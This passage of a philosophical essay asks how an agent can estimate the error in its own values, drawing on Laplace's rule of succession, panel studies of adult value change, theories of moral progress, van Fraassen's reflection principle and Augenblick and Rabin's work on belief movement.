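An agent can apply the same reasoning to its own past. Suppose Ruth is 68 and looks back over five decades of adult life. In her twenties she stopped believing that wives should obey their husbands. In her thirties she stopped thinking homosexuality was shameful, and in her forties she began to care about poverty in distant countries. Her values didn't change in her fifties, but in her sixties she raised the weight she gives animals from 0.1 to 0.3. She regards all four changes as corrections, and before each one she felt as confident as she does now. She may misremember her earlier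 values, but assume for now that she doesn't.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such records. If something has happened in s of the last n periods, the probability that it will happen in the next is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the underlying rate stays the same and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Ruth made corrections in four of five decades, so the rule gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, that she will make another in the next decade. The number is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that corrections of values occur at a constant rate.

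The answer depends somewhat on how Ruth divides up her life. If she counts in five-year periods, she has four corrections in ten periods, and the same rule gives a 64% chance of at least one correction in the next ten years. For societies, it is hard to decide what counts as a separate case. If twenty past societies all had grave blind spots, the rule gives a probability of 21/22, or 95%, that the next one does too. But societies inherit values from each other. If the twenty amount to only three independent cases, the probability falls to 4/5, or 80%.

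Ruth's 71% is the probability that she will make a correction, not the probability that she is wrong now. She may have an error that she won't notice for thirty years, or ever. Caligula, the character from the debate about expressivism who coherently loves suffering, would have no corrections in his record. After five decades without one, the rule would give him a one-in-seven chance of a correction in the next, although his values could hardly be worse. A record of corrections contains only errors that somebody eventually found, so it is no evidence about how common fundamental errors are.

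The frequency of past corrections also doesn't show how large the remaining error is. Suppose that Ruth's corrections all go in the same direction, that each is a fixed fraction r of the one before, and that the most recent had size 1. The corrections still to come are then r, r², r³ and so on, which add up to r/(1 − r). This total is 1 if r = 0.5 and 9 if r = 0.9. These figures are illustrations too. Ruth corrects herself every time in both cases, so she can't tell from the frequency of her corrections which case she is in.

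| Each correction as a fraction of the one before | Sizes of the last four corrections | Error still to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.37, 1.23, 1.11, 1 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 1.17, 1.11, 1.05, 1 | 19 |

If Ruth could measure the size of her past corrections, she could easily tell the top row from the other two, but she would find it much harder to tell the bottom two apart. Those rows never differ by more than 0.2, yet one leaves twice as much error as the other. The direction of the corrections also matters. If they shrink by a tenth each time but alternate in direction, so that each one overshoots and the next partly reverses it, the remaining error is about 0.47 instead of 9.

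### Whether progress leaves less to correct

One might object that the Romans had far more to correct than we do. A society that abolishes slavery has removed one of the largest errors it could make. If each correction leaves less to correct, estimates of our own likely error based on earlier societies will be too high.

Williams replies that moral error is unlikely to vanish in a single generation. The first generation without moral errors will probably have been raised by people who had very few, and he says ours wasn't. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if his generation's values are correct, it is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation without errors, and even more naive for us than for the Romans, because our society is changing quickly and theirs was more stable.

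This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the remaining error is close to zero. In the shrinking series, a correction of size 1 can be followed by almost nothing only if r is almost 0. Even if each correction is half as large as the last, the remaining error is as large as the last generation's correction. The reply doesn't show that we are as wrong as the Romans were, but Williams only needs the remaining error to be large enough for a catastrophe. Something much less bad than slavery could be a catastrophe if it affected millions.

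The loss from a society's moral error can also grow while its values move closer to the correct ones. If a society halves its ancestors' error about the importance of animals but farms four times as many of them, the loss from that error may double.

A critic could instead argue that we are better placed than the Romans to notice our moral mistakes, because we have modern science, mass education and a long record of other people's mistakes. Williams doubts how much these help. He points out that many members of the public and of the US legislature reject evolution or human-caused climate change despite near consensus among experts, and that experts in ethics haven't reached a consensus. This shows that our ways of finding mistakes are unreliable, but they could still be better than Rome's. If they are, we have reason to expect that we will find and correct more errors in the near future and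 have fewer after that.

### Corrections and drift

So far every past change has counted as a correction, a revision that brought values closer to the standard of correctness. But some may have been drift, caused by something that doesn't track the standard. Ruth calls her four changes corrections because she judges them by the values she has now. Someone who had lowered his animal weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would be just as confident that he had corrected a mistake. If the correct weight is 0.5, Ruth's change to her animal weight reduced her error from 0.4 to 0.2, while his change raised his error from 0 to 0.2.

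Almost any series of changes in a person's values looks like progress when judged by the values they end with. If a coin toss moves the weight a person gives to animals up or down by 0.05 every decade, their weight one decade ago was 0.05 from its present value. The typical distance is 0.1 for four decades ago and 0.15 for nine. Their earlier selves seem to have been approaching the truth, although the changes were random. The steps don't get smaller, so someone looking for signs of progress should examine the size of each step and not how close it came to their present view.

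Suppose Ruth now gives each of her changes a 50% chance of having been a correction. Her expected number of corrections is then two, and Laplace's rule gives a (2 + 1)/7, or 43%, chance of a correction in the next decade. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because if her latest change was drift, she was closer to the truth before it, and her present weight includes the mistake.

A revision implies a minimum amount of error, whichever way it went. Wherever the correct animal weight lies, its distances from 0.1 and 0.3 must add up to at least 0.2, so either the old weight or the new one was wrong by at least 0.1. If Ruth has no more reason to trust her present self than her past self, and expects the same error from both, her expected error now is at least 0.1. The argument holds only if the same weight was correct before and after the change. The correct weight might have changed if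 the standard is her own idealised values and those changed too, or if new circumstances called for a different weight.

### How much adults change their values

Ruth's four changes are invented, but researchers have measured how often real people's values change. They use panel studies, in which the same people answer the same questions over several years. Many of these studies use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges ten broad values, such as security, power and benevolence, in a circle. Neighboring values have compatible goals, and opposite ones conflict. For example, wanting excitement conflicts with wanting safety and tradition.

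Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each person, they correlated the order of importance of nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.61, ranging from 0.48 among people born between 1980 and 1992 to 0.64 among baby boomers.

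They also checked whether people who cared more than others about a value in one survey still did in a later one. This correlation averaged 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore appeared within three years, which suggests that much of it came from inconsistent answers or passing moods. If all of the short-term shortfall were noise of this kind, the twelve-year correlation without noise would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. This rough calculation is not from the study. The sample is unlikely to be typical, because only 24% of the original 6,700 respondents completed every survey, and they were older on average than the rest.

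Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found a similar mixture of movement and stability in Germany. They followed one sample of 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when the average age was 28, to 2017. Over 40% of the variation in answers came from the same people answering differently at different times, but steady trends within individuals explained only 2.8% to 5.5%. The importance the activists gave to conservation, which covers security, tradition and social order, rose on average from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. In a representative German sample that covered 26 years, conservation and concern for others also rose with age, while concern for success and power fell.

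*The structure of intraindividual value change* used four longitudinal studies to show that when people come to attach more importance to one value, they also attach slightly more to compatible values and less to conflicting ones. Someone who counts each of these changes as a separate correction will overstate how many errors they have found.

These studies don't show directly whether the changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, using 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compared two explanations of why someone's answers differ from one interview to the next. In the active updating model, a person changes their mind and starts from the new view next time. In the settled dispositions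 model, a person's answers vary around a fixed tendency for temporary reasons.

If people update, their answer in the second interview should predict their answer in the third better than their first answer does, whereas if their dispositions are settled, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted the third answer as α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁, where y₁ and y₂ are the first two answers, α is a constant, β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight given to the two earlier answers. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 is a sign of updating.

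One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had really changed their mind, we would expect about half, or 129, to repeat the new answer at the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of lasting change. Around 40% of the 183 items showed no evidence of updating. The rate of lasting change was below 1% for most items and never above 5%. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, largely because a new president took office during the study. Structural equation models of more than 500 questions from the same panels give even stronger evidence of settled dispositions.

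Even low rates of change can add up over a lifetime. Suppose a person has a constant 1% chance every two years of making a lasting change to any given answer. Over forty years, she has an 18% chance of changing that answer and can expect to change about 33 of the 183 answers. This is only an illustration, but it shows that Ruth's history is compatible with the data.

Later research covered more countries. *Change in personal culture over the life course* combined 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people change lastingly, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that researchers had disagreed partly because they asked whether people change rather than how much. Edelmann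 and colleagues analysed 610 items from seven surveys in five countries and found that change within individuals was common but explained only a small share of the systematic variation.

People can be settled in their values and badly wrong, so none of this shows that adults' values are nearly right. The methods can also miss a change that everyone makes together. If all the participants in a study raised their concern for animals by the same amount, their ranking wouldn't change, and Kiley and Vaisey's constant α would absorb the shift. A society's values can also change without many people changing their minds, because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Someone who has barely changed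 since 25 may therefore learn more about their likely errors from how values have changed since their grandparents' generation than from their own history.

### Possible signs of correction

If people who start with different values end up agreeing, one explanation is that they have responded to the same good reasons. Values have converged less in recent decades than one might expect. The World Values Survey has interviewed representative samples of people around the world since 1981, asking 40 questions about values in every round. In the 76 countries with at least two rounds of data, national averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. The gap widened most on tolerance and individual freedom. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%. However, neighbouring countries became more alike.

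Two countries' values can diverge even if both countries are correcting errors. Between their first and most recent surveys, Australians' average rating of how justifiable divorce is rose from 0.45 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Pakistanis' rose from 0.10 to 0.15. If divorce is entirely justifiable, both countries moved towards the truth, but the gap widened because Australia moved faster. The share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. If there is one right answer for both countries, they can't both have moved closer to it. Convergence doesn't show that countries are correcting errors either, since they can come to agree because they trade with each other or watch the same films.

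The cause of a change is often better evidence. If someone stops caring about a robot dog's happiness because she learns that it isn't conscious, the fact that changed her mind is relevant to how much its happiness matters. If she had stopped caring because her friends laughed at her, the cause would not be relevant. Real causes are harder to classify. Answers to all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions about gay rights showed signs of lasting change, during a period when President Obama and other Democratic leaders came out in favour of gay marriage. People may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have followed their leaders. When values change because generations replace one another, hardly anyone with the old view has to be convinced by an argument, but the young may still have accepted the new view for good reasons.

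Some changes in values come with ageing or with events such as having children. The German activists cared more about security and tradition at 46 than at 28. They may have learned something in between, or they may simply have had more to lose. We can't tell which from the timing of the change or from its occurrence in other samples.

The stability of a new value is, on its own, weak evidence that the value is right. Most adults' values are stable, including opposite values in different people, and indoctrination can produce lasting convictions. A reversal is stronger evidence of error. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933, so at least one of those decisions was probably a mistake, though it may have been more about the policy's effects than about values. Williams criticises the amendment because overturning it required a large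 majority, even though later legislators, unlike the amendment's drafters, would have seen how Prohibition worked.

People who used to hold the old view and now prefer the new one have some claim to understand the case for both. Their testimony isn't independent evidence that the change was good, since they are by definition the people it won over. It is better to compare how many people change in each direction after considering both views. If twenty people move from A to B for every one who moves from B to A, something favours B, but it could be social pressure. There may also be few people who have held both views, if the abortion question is typical, since no more than about 18 people in a sample of 2,259 showed signs of lasting change in either direction.

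The more common these signs are after corrections than after drift, the more they should affect an agent's confidence. Suppose each sign appears after 80% of corrections and 60% of drifts. If Ruth starts 50% confident that a change was a correction, one sign raises her confidence to 57%. All four would raise it to 76% if they were independent. They often aren't, because one cause, such as a new school curriculum, can make children from different families agree, give them arguments for the new view, and keep them loyal to it as adults.

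### Moral progress and cultural drift

Accounts of moral progress try to explain why a change might be a correction. In her 1999 article *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams argues that progress in moral beliefs consists of understanding more deeply the moral concepts people already have. On this account, someone who came to see that equality before the law also applies to women better understood what her existing concept of equality required. An agent can therefore examine its own record by asking whether each change reflected a better understanding of a commitment it already had. But an agent's commitments can support different changes. Nadia, who gave hens a weight of 0.3, had one commitment that implied 0.5 and another that implied 0.1.

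In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell treat inclusion, the extension of moral concern to more people and to animals, as central. They suggest that humans evolved to develop exclusive moral attitudes when they see signs of threat from outsiders, such as disease, violence and competition for resources, and can become more inclusive when they are secure. Progress is therefore possible but easily reversed. An agent that grew up in a frightened society would have some reason to suspect that its own values give outsiders too little weight. This inference assumes that inclusive values are better, which the theory of how they arise doesn't establish. Security could lead people to extend their concern too far, perhaps to things that have no interests.

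Buchanan and Powell describe two further kinds of change. People can moralise something, by starting to treat it as a moral matter, or demoralise it, by ceasing to do so. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, thinks history shows that these processes are surprisingly open-ended. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. In England, illegitimate birth was a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century and now has almost no moral significance. Sustainability became a clearly articulated value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. If Hopster is right, an agent can't find all its errors by checking how much weight it gives the values it already has, because it may lack an important one.

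Hopster also takes seriously the idea that moral norms are often responses to problems that societies face in living together. If so, a change in norms may be a response to new problems rather than a correction or drift. For example, a medieval village with no concept of sustainability may have made no mistake if it could do little harm to the planet. When changed circumstances alter what matters, counting every past change as the correction of an error overstates how wrong people were.

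The economist Robin Hanson is much more pessimistic. He argues that there used to be many separate cultures, and that war, famine and disease eliminated many of those with harmful customs. Today there are fewer, larger cultures, which seldom collapse, and their values change quickly as people imitate prestigious people or follow social movements. He thinks that with so little selection between cultures, most change is now drift and likely to be harmful. He sees very low birth rates as one sign of this, because a culture that doesn't replace its members eventually shrinks.

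Hanson judges a culture by whether it can survive and spread, which few people would accept as a standard of moral correctness. Plenty of cruel societies survived for centuries, and selection did little to stop them keeping slaves. The World Values Survey also fits poorly with the idea that the world is merging into one culture, although neighbouring countries have grown more similar. But his argument still challenges people who believe in moral progress. Even if moral truth has nothing to do with survival, they need to explain what moves values towards it, and whether that influence is strong enough to outweigh prestige and fashion.

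The expected error depends heavily on how strongly reflection pulls an agent's values towards the correct ones. Suppose that each decade the weight an agent gives to animals receives a random push of typical size 0.05, up or down, and reflection closes a tenth of the gap between that weight and the correct one. In the long run, the typical error settles at about 0.11. If reflection closes half the gap instead, the typical error falls to about 0.06, but it never reaches zero because new pushes keep arriving. With no pull towards the correct weight, the error grows without limit, and an agent that began with no error would typically be wrong by 0.25 after 25 decades. Panel studies could in principle measure how far the weight moves each decade, but researchers would need to know the correct weight to learn how much of the movement is pull and how much is push.

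## Expected learning and the size of future revisions

An agent can also consider likely future revisions instead of past ones. If Ruth expects to read and think about animals over the next ten years, she can ask how far her weight of 0.3 is likely to move. The answer isn't necessarily a good estimate of how wrong she is now.

### Why the direction is unpredictable

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends the reflection principle, which he first proposed in 1984. Under this principle, if I suppose that my credence in a claim will be x at some later time, then on that supposition my credence in it now should also be x. It follows that my present credence should equal the average of the credences I may come to have, weighted by how likely I think each one is. For people without exact credences, van Fraassen requires only that their present opinion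 lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold.

His main example is a weather forecaster called Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening. Someone studies Piero's manual and finds that, whatever data arrive overnight, he will lower the figure to under 20% by morning. Piero's procedures are clearly flawed, because if he already knows that the morning figure will be lower, he shouldn't be saying 50% in the evening.

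Van Fraassen applies the same reasoning to values. Piero's son Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He will therefore trade three marbles for one block today and trade nine blocks to get the three marbles back next year. He ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could have predicted from the start. Van Fraassen no longer relies on such trades, because they depend on a simplified theory of choice. He now argues that someone who violates the principle can't regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her mind.

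An agent that expects to learn in the standard Bayesian way automatically obeys the principle. When it learns evidence E, it adopts the credence it already had in the claim supposing E is true. By the laws of probability, its present credence is the average of these conditional credences, weighted by the probability of each possible piece of evidence. So if some possible evidence would raise its credence, other possible evidence would have to lower it.

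Tomas, who also gave animals a weight of 0.3, violates the principle. He was 90% confident that reflection would leave the weight unchanged and 10% confident that it would raise it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is 0.32. If he trusts his procedure, and the weight is meant to be his average estimate rather than the most likely figure, he should move to 0.32 now. His weight will then probably fall by 0.02, but it has a one-in-ten chance of rising by 0.18, so the expected change is zero. An agent can therefore know which way its estimate will probably move, but if it expects to learn rationally, it can't consistently expect an average change other than zero.

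### How far an agent should expect to move

The size of a revision is easier to predict. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that a rational agent's credence moves, on average, exactly as much as its uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the squared change in credence and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and zero when the agent is certain either way.

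If the agent moves from p to q, the difference between its movement and its loss of uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling the q² terms gives the right side. The agent knows 2p − 1 before it learns anything, and by the reflection principle p − q is zero on average. The right side is therefore zero on average, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

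Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in a claim and is about to learn for certain whether it is true. Its credence has an 80% chance of rising by 0.2, a squared change of 0.04, and a 20% chance of falling by 0.8, a squared change of 0.64. Its expected movement is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Its uncertainty falls from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to zero.

The relation also holds when the news arrives in stages. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin, starting with a credence of 1/4 that both will land heads. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 1/2, also a movement of 1/16, and the second toss then takes it to 0 or 1, which adds 1/4. Her total movement is 1/16 half the time and 5/16 the other half. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4. Measuring movement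 by distance instead of squared distance would not give the same total, because a credence can change in many tiny steps whose lengths add up to almost any figure.

An animal weight is a quantity rather than a claim that is true or false, so the agent needs a variance as well as an estimate. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared change in the estimate equals the expected fall in variance. The present estimate's error is the change from the present estimate to the later one plus the error that remains. Because the later estimate is the average of what the agent then believes, the remaining error averages zero whatever the later estimate is. The expected squares of the change and the remaining error therefore add up to the expected square of the present error. The expected squares of the present and remaining errors are the present variance and the expected later variance, so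 the expected squared change is the difference between them.

Suppose Ruth's estimate of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.2, and she expects ten years of learning to reduce this to 0.1. The variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so her expected squared revision is 0.03. We can call the square root of that, about 0.17, her typical revision.

She may make this change all at once or gradually. If she expects ten equal steps, each has an expected square of 0.003 and a typical size of about 0.055. The steps add up to about 0.55, but they often cancel out, so she will typically end up 0.17 from where she started.

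### Error that no revision will reveal

Ruth's typical revision is smaller than her typical error because she doesn't expect to learn everything. Before learning, her expected squared error is 0.04. She expects learning to remove 0.03 of that and leave 0.01. This split depends entirely on how much she will learn.

| Typical error Ruth expects to be left with | Typical revision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
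| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

Her typical error today is 0.2 in every row. In the bottom row she expects to learn nothing useful, so she expects no revision, like someone in a closed community or someone asking a question that no available evidence bears on. If she judged her values by how much she expected to change them, she would conclude they were perfect. Fundamental errors never appear as revisions, and neither does most of the error Tomas expected as a realist.

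Ruth also learns nothing new about her present error from her expected revisions, because she calculated the 0.17 from two numbers she supplied herself. If her standard deviation should have been 0.4 instead of 0.2, her typical revision should have been 0.39. Thinking "I will probably change my mind a good deal" only restates her present uncertainty as a prediction, so it adds no evidence that she is wrong.

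The calculation can still expose an inconsistency. Variance can't fall below zero, so the expected squared revision can't exceed the present variance. Suppose Ruth looks at her past and decides there is a 50% chance that she will move the animal weight by 0.2, in one direction or the other, within ten years. Her expected squared revision is then at least 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. If she expects those changes to come from rational learning, her standard deviation now must be at least √0.02, or about 0.14, so she can't also claim to be sure of the weight to within a few hundredths. If she had been that sure, her history gives her a reason to widen her credences.

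### Rare, large revisions

Very different patterns of future revisions can give an expected squared revision of about 0.03. If nine in ten of an agent's revisions have size 0.02 and one in ten has size 0.6, the expected square is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.03636. The rare large revisions account for 99% of this.

An agent with a short record of revisions will often have seen no large ones. If each revision has a 10% chance of being large, the chance that five in a row are all small is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An agent with that record would estimate its typical revision at 0.02, when the correct figure is 0.19. It would need 29 revisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large one, and few people revise their basic values that often.

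Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which steady, reassuring movement is rational. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has the same small chance of making one each day. Suppose 100 days remain and his chance of winning is one half. Each day without a gaffe raises an observer's credence that he will win, but never by more than 0.007. If he gets through all 100 days, her credence reaches 1 with a total squared movement of about 0.003, far below the expected total of 0.25. The rest of that expected total comes from the futures in which he makes a gaffe and her credence drops to zero.

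Someone's confidence in a moral view can grow in the same way. Each book she reads without finding a decisive objection makes her a little more confident, perhaps rightly. But she can infer little from this about how much she would have to revise her view if she did find one.

For this reason, a single record can show that an agent has updated irrationally only if it is volatile. If a rational agent's credence starts at 0.5, its expected total movement is at most 0.25, and since movement is never negative, the total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Augenblick and Rabin use a more complicated argument to lower this cutoff to about 2.07, and they suspect that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Someone who went from 0.5 to 0.9 and then swung three times between 0.9 and 0.1 would pass 2.07, which would mean she was either very unlucky or overreacting.

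### Testing a record of revisions

With many records, an agent or a researcher can compare how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin did this using 593,218 probability estimates from 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Some forecasters seem consistently more prone to this excess movement than others. Among forecasters who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

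Careless reporting can also produce extra movement. If an agent's reports vary randomly around its real opinion with variance σ², the noise adds 2σ² to the expected squared difference between one report and the next. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise alone could explain their result only if forecasters whose real credence was 0.5 gave answers with a standard deviation of 0.13. They find that much noise implausible.

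Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger gap. They used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked 2,459 Americans about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months. Each person answered two or three times, four months apart. Respondents gave probabilities for several ranges of pay, so Brown and Chan could estimate the mean and variance of each person's beliefs. Squared movement in beliefs was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, compared with 100% under rational learning. Their simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Respondents also changed their expectations more after offers that were better than expected.

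The wage figure calls for some caution because each survey asked about a new four-month period, so people weren't estimating exactly the same quantity twice, and because most of them had jobs and weren't looking for another. Brown and Chan also acknowledge that someone who updates correctly can fail the test if their starting beliefs were mistaken. But mistaken starting beliefs are one of the most interesting possibilities for an agent estimating its own error.

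Suppose Ruth and many people like her expected an average squared revision of 0.03 in their animal weights, but the actual average was 0.15. If they began too confident, and their later variance of 0.01 is right, then their original variance should have been 0.16, which means their typical error was 0.4 rather than 0.2. But they might have started with a sensible amount of uncertainty and overreacted to whatever they read last, in which case their values have been shifting for no good reason. The ratio of actual to expected revision isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

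Too little movement is also a warning sign. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to evidence, or neglecting what one knew before it arrived, makes beliefs move too much for the certainty gained. Underreaction makes them move too little, and so does confirmation bias if it is strong enough. If hundreds of people lowered their standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.05 over a decade, they should have expected an average squared revision of 0.0375. If none of their estimates moved by more than 0.02, the average was at most 0.0004, and they have probably become confident without learning much.

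Passing the test is weak evidence of being right. An agent that is certain of a false view and never changes its mind passes perfectly, because its beliefs show no movement and no loss of uncertainty. Someone who ignores every argument for the other side but responds properly to the rest also passes, because her beliefs match those of a rational person who never heard those arguments. Augenblick and Rabin can catch some of these cases in forecasting by adding the actual outcome to the end of each record. Ruth can't do this, because she will never see an outcome that settles what animals are worth.

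### When the scale is unknown

An election forecast is a credence between 0 and 1, and that number determines how uncertain the forecast is. This usually isn't true of estimates about values. An estimate of 0.3 for an animal's moral weight could have a standard deviation of 0.01 or 10, so we can't tell from the estimate alone how much to expect it to change.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for any sequence of such estimates, there is some set of possible values and some process of rational learning that makes the sequence arbitrarily likely. For example, a rational estimate can swing a hundred times between 0.01 and 0.99 if the answer could be ten billion or minus ten billion as well as 0 or 1, because a tiny chance of discovering one of those extremes can offset each swing. If 0 and 1 were the only possible answers, such a sequence would be absurd.

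For example, suppose Ruth's estimate of the weight is 0.5 and she is 99.9% sure that it will soon fall to 0.1. She can expect this without violating the reflection principle if she assigns the remaining 0.1% to a discovery that would raise her estimate to about 400. An observer who sees only the fall can't tell whether she expected it irrationally or had this remote possibility in mind.

Limiting the possible weights would restore some bound on the expected size of revisions. If the correct weight must lie between 0 and 1, an agent with an estimate of 0.3 can have a total expected squared movement of at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, however long it keeps learning. If the weight could be as high as 5, the maximum is 0.3 × 4.7 = 1.41. With a lower limit of zero and no upper limit, an estimate of 0.1 still has at most a one-in-five chance of rising to 0.5 at the next step, because the expected value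 of the next estimate must equal the current one.

But someone has to justify the limits. A person who thinks the animal weight can't exceed 1 may be relying on the moral assumption she ought to doubt. Whole moral theories may not share a unit in which to state a limit.

Panel studies of values record people's answers but not how uncertain they were, so researchers can't compare movement with the fall in variance. Brown and Chan make the same point about wage expectations, since almost any change is rational if the person's beliefs were spread widely enough. To find out whether people revise their values too much, researchers would have to ask for a range around each answer and repeat the survey years later. They would also have to account for noise, since much of the variation in answers about values is temporary. If the noise in answers about the animal weight had a standard deviation of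 0.1, it would add an average of 0.02 to each squared difference, two-thirds as much as the 0.03 that Ruth expects from learning.

### When an agent expects to be corrupted

All these calculations assume that the agent expects to learn rationally. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he has himself tied to the mast before he hears it. As van Fraassen reads the story, Ulysses believes that steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but he also expects to believe, while the song lasts, that doing so would lead to happiness. He can predict the direction in which his opinion will change, but he would be foolish to adopt the later opinion now.

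Van Fraassen defends the principle in two ways. First, the principle covers only genuine opinions. If the song would leave Ulysses controlled by impulses, what he says while hearing it doesn't express a genuine opinion, any more than a hypnotised man's words do. Second, if Ulysses will still be able to think, he should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should say that, having been warned, she will discount any new attraction to materialism, rather than calmly predict that she will become a materialist. He compares her to people who forecast rain from the ache in their chilblains and learn to ignore a little extra pain when their chilblains get worse.

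This is good advice about how to behave, but an agent that wants to estimate its error needs a forecast of its future revisions. Suppose a 28-year-old learns that the German activists came to care more about security and tradition as they aged, and expects the same to happen to her. How she should respond depends on why she thinks the change happens. If she thinks age brings insight, she should shift her values part of the way now. If she thinks it just gives people more to lose, she should keep her current values and perhaps plan to resist the change.

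*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the unqualified principle would be a mistake. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. This gives you no reason to believe it now. Briggs adds a case closer to values, in which an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She expects that if she enrols, she will come to have credence 0.9 in God, but her enrolling wouldn't be evidence that God exists.

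Briggs therefore proposes a qualified principle, under which an agent should defer to its future credences only if it is certain that it will update in the standard way on true evidence. Few people can be certain of that, but Briggs also derives a more general "distorted" version, on which an agent that is nearly certain should come close to obeying the original. On this view, someone who expects to go wrong later isn't incoherent now. Bettors may be able to exploit her, as they can exploit Pierino, but they would be exploiting her doubt about her future self.

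Suppose Ruth is 95% confident that she will learn rationally, with the expected squared revision of 0.03. She sees a 5% chance that she will fall in with friends who talk her out of caring about animals, whatever the evidence, and bring her weight down to zero. Her expected future weight is then 0.285 instead of 0.3. The drop of 0.015 comes entirely from drift, so she shouldn't lower her weight today. Her expected squared revision becomes 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.09, or 0.033, and about a seventh of that comes from a change she would regret. If she treated the whole figure as a measure of her present error, she would be counting her friends' future influence as a mistake she has already made.

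It is sometimes hard to tell whether an expected change is corruption. Briggs describes a case from Luc Bovens in which a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs thinks she should keep believing the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence isn't the same as having it. But if most discoveries like hers fail under scrutiny, that already seems to be evidence against this one. Similarly, a student who has just become convinced that animals matter as much as people may know that most converts relax their view after a year. This gives her a reason to be less confident now if they relax because they hear good objections, but not if they relax because they miss eating animal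 products.

### Whether rational change can be predictable

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that even a fully rational person can expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with blanks, which can be filled in to make an English word if and only if the coin landed heads. She has seven seconds to look. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that there is a word and she finds it, a 1/4 chance that there is one and she misses it, and a 1/2 chance that there is none.

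On the standard account, Haley's credence in heads goes to 1 if she finds a word and 1/3 if she doesn't. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is 1/2, so she can't predict a change. Dorst thinks this overlooks that a string that can be completed may look faintly like a word even to someone who can't complete it. He suggests that if there is a word and Haley misses it, the rational credence for her is 2/3, although she can't be sure that it is. The average is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58. She should expect the rational credence to rise, because finding a word is easier to interpret than failing to find one.

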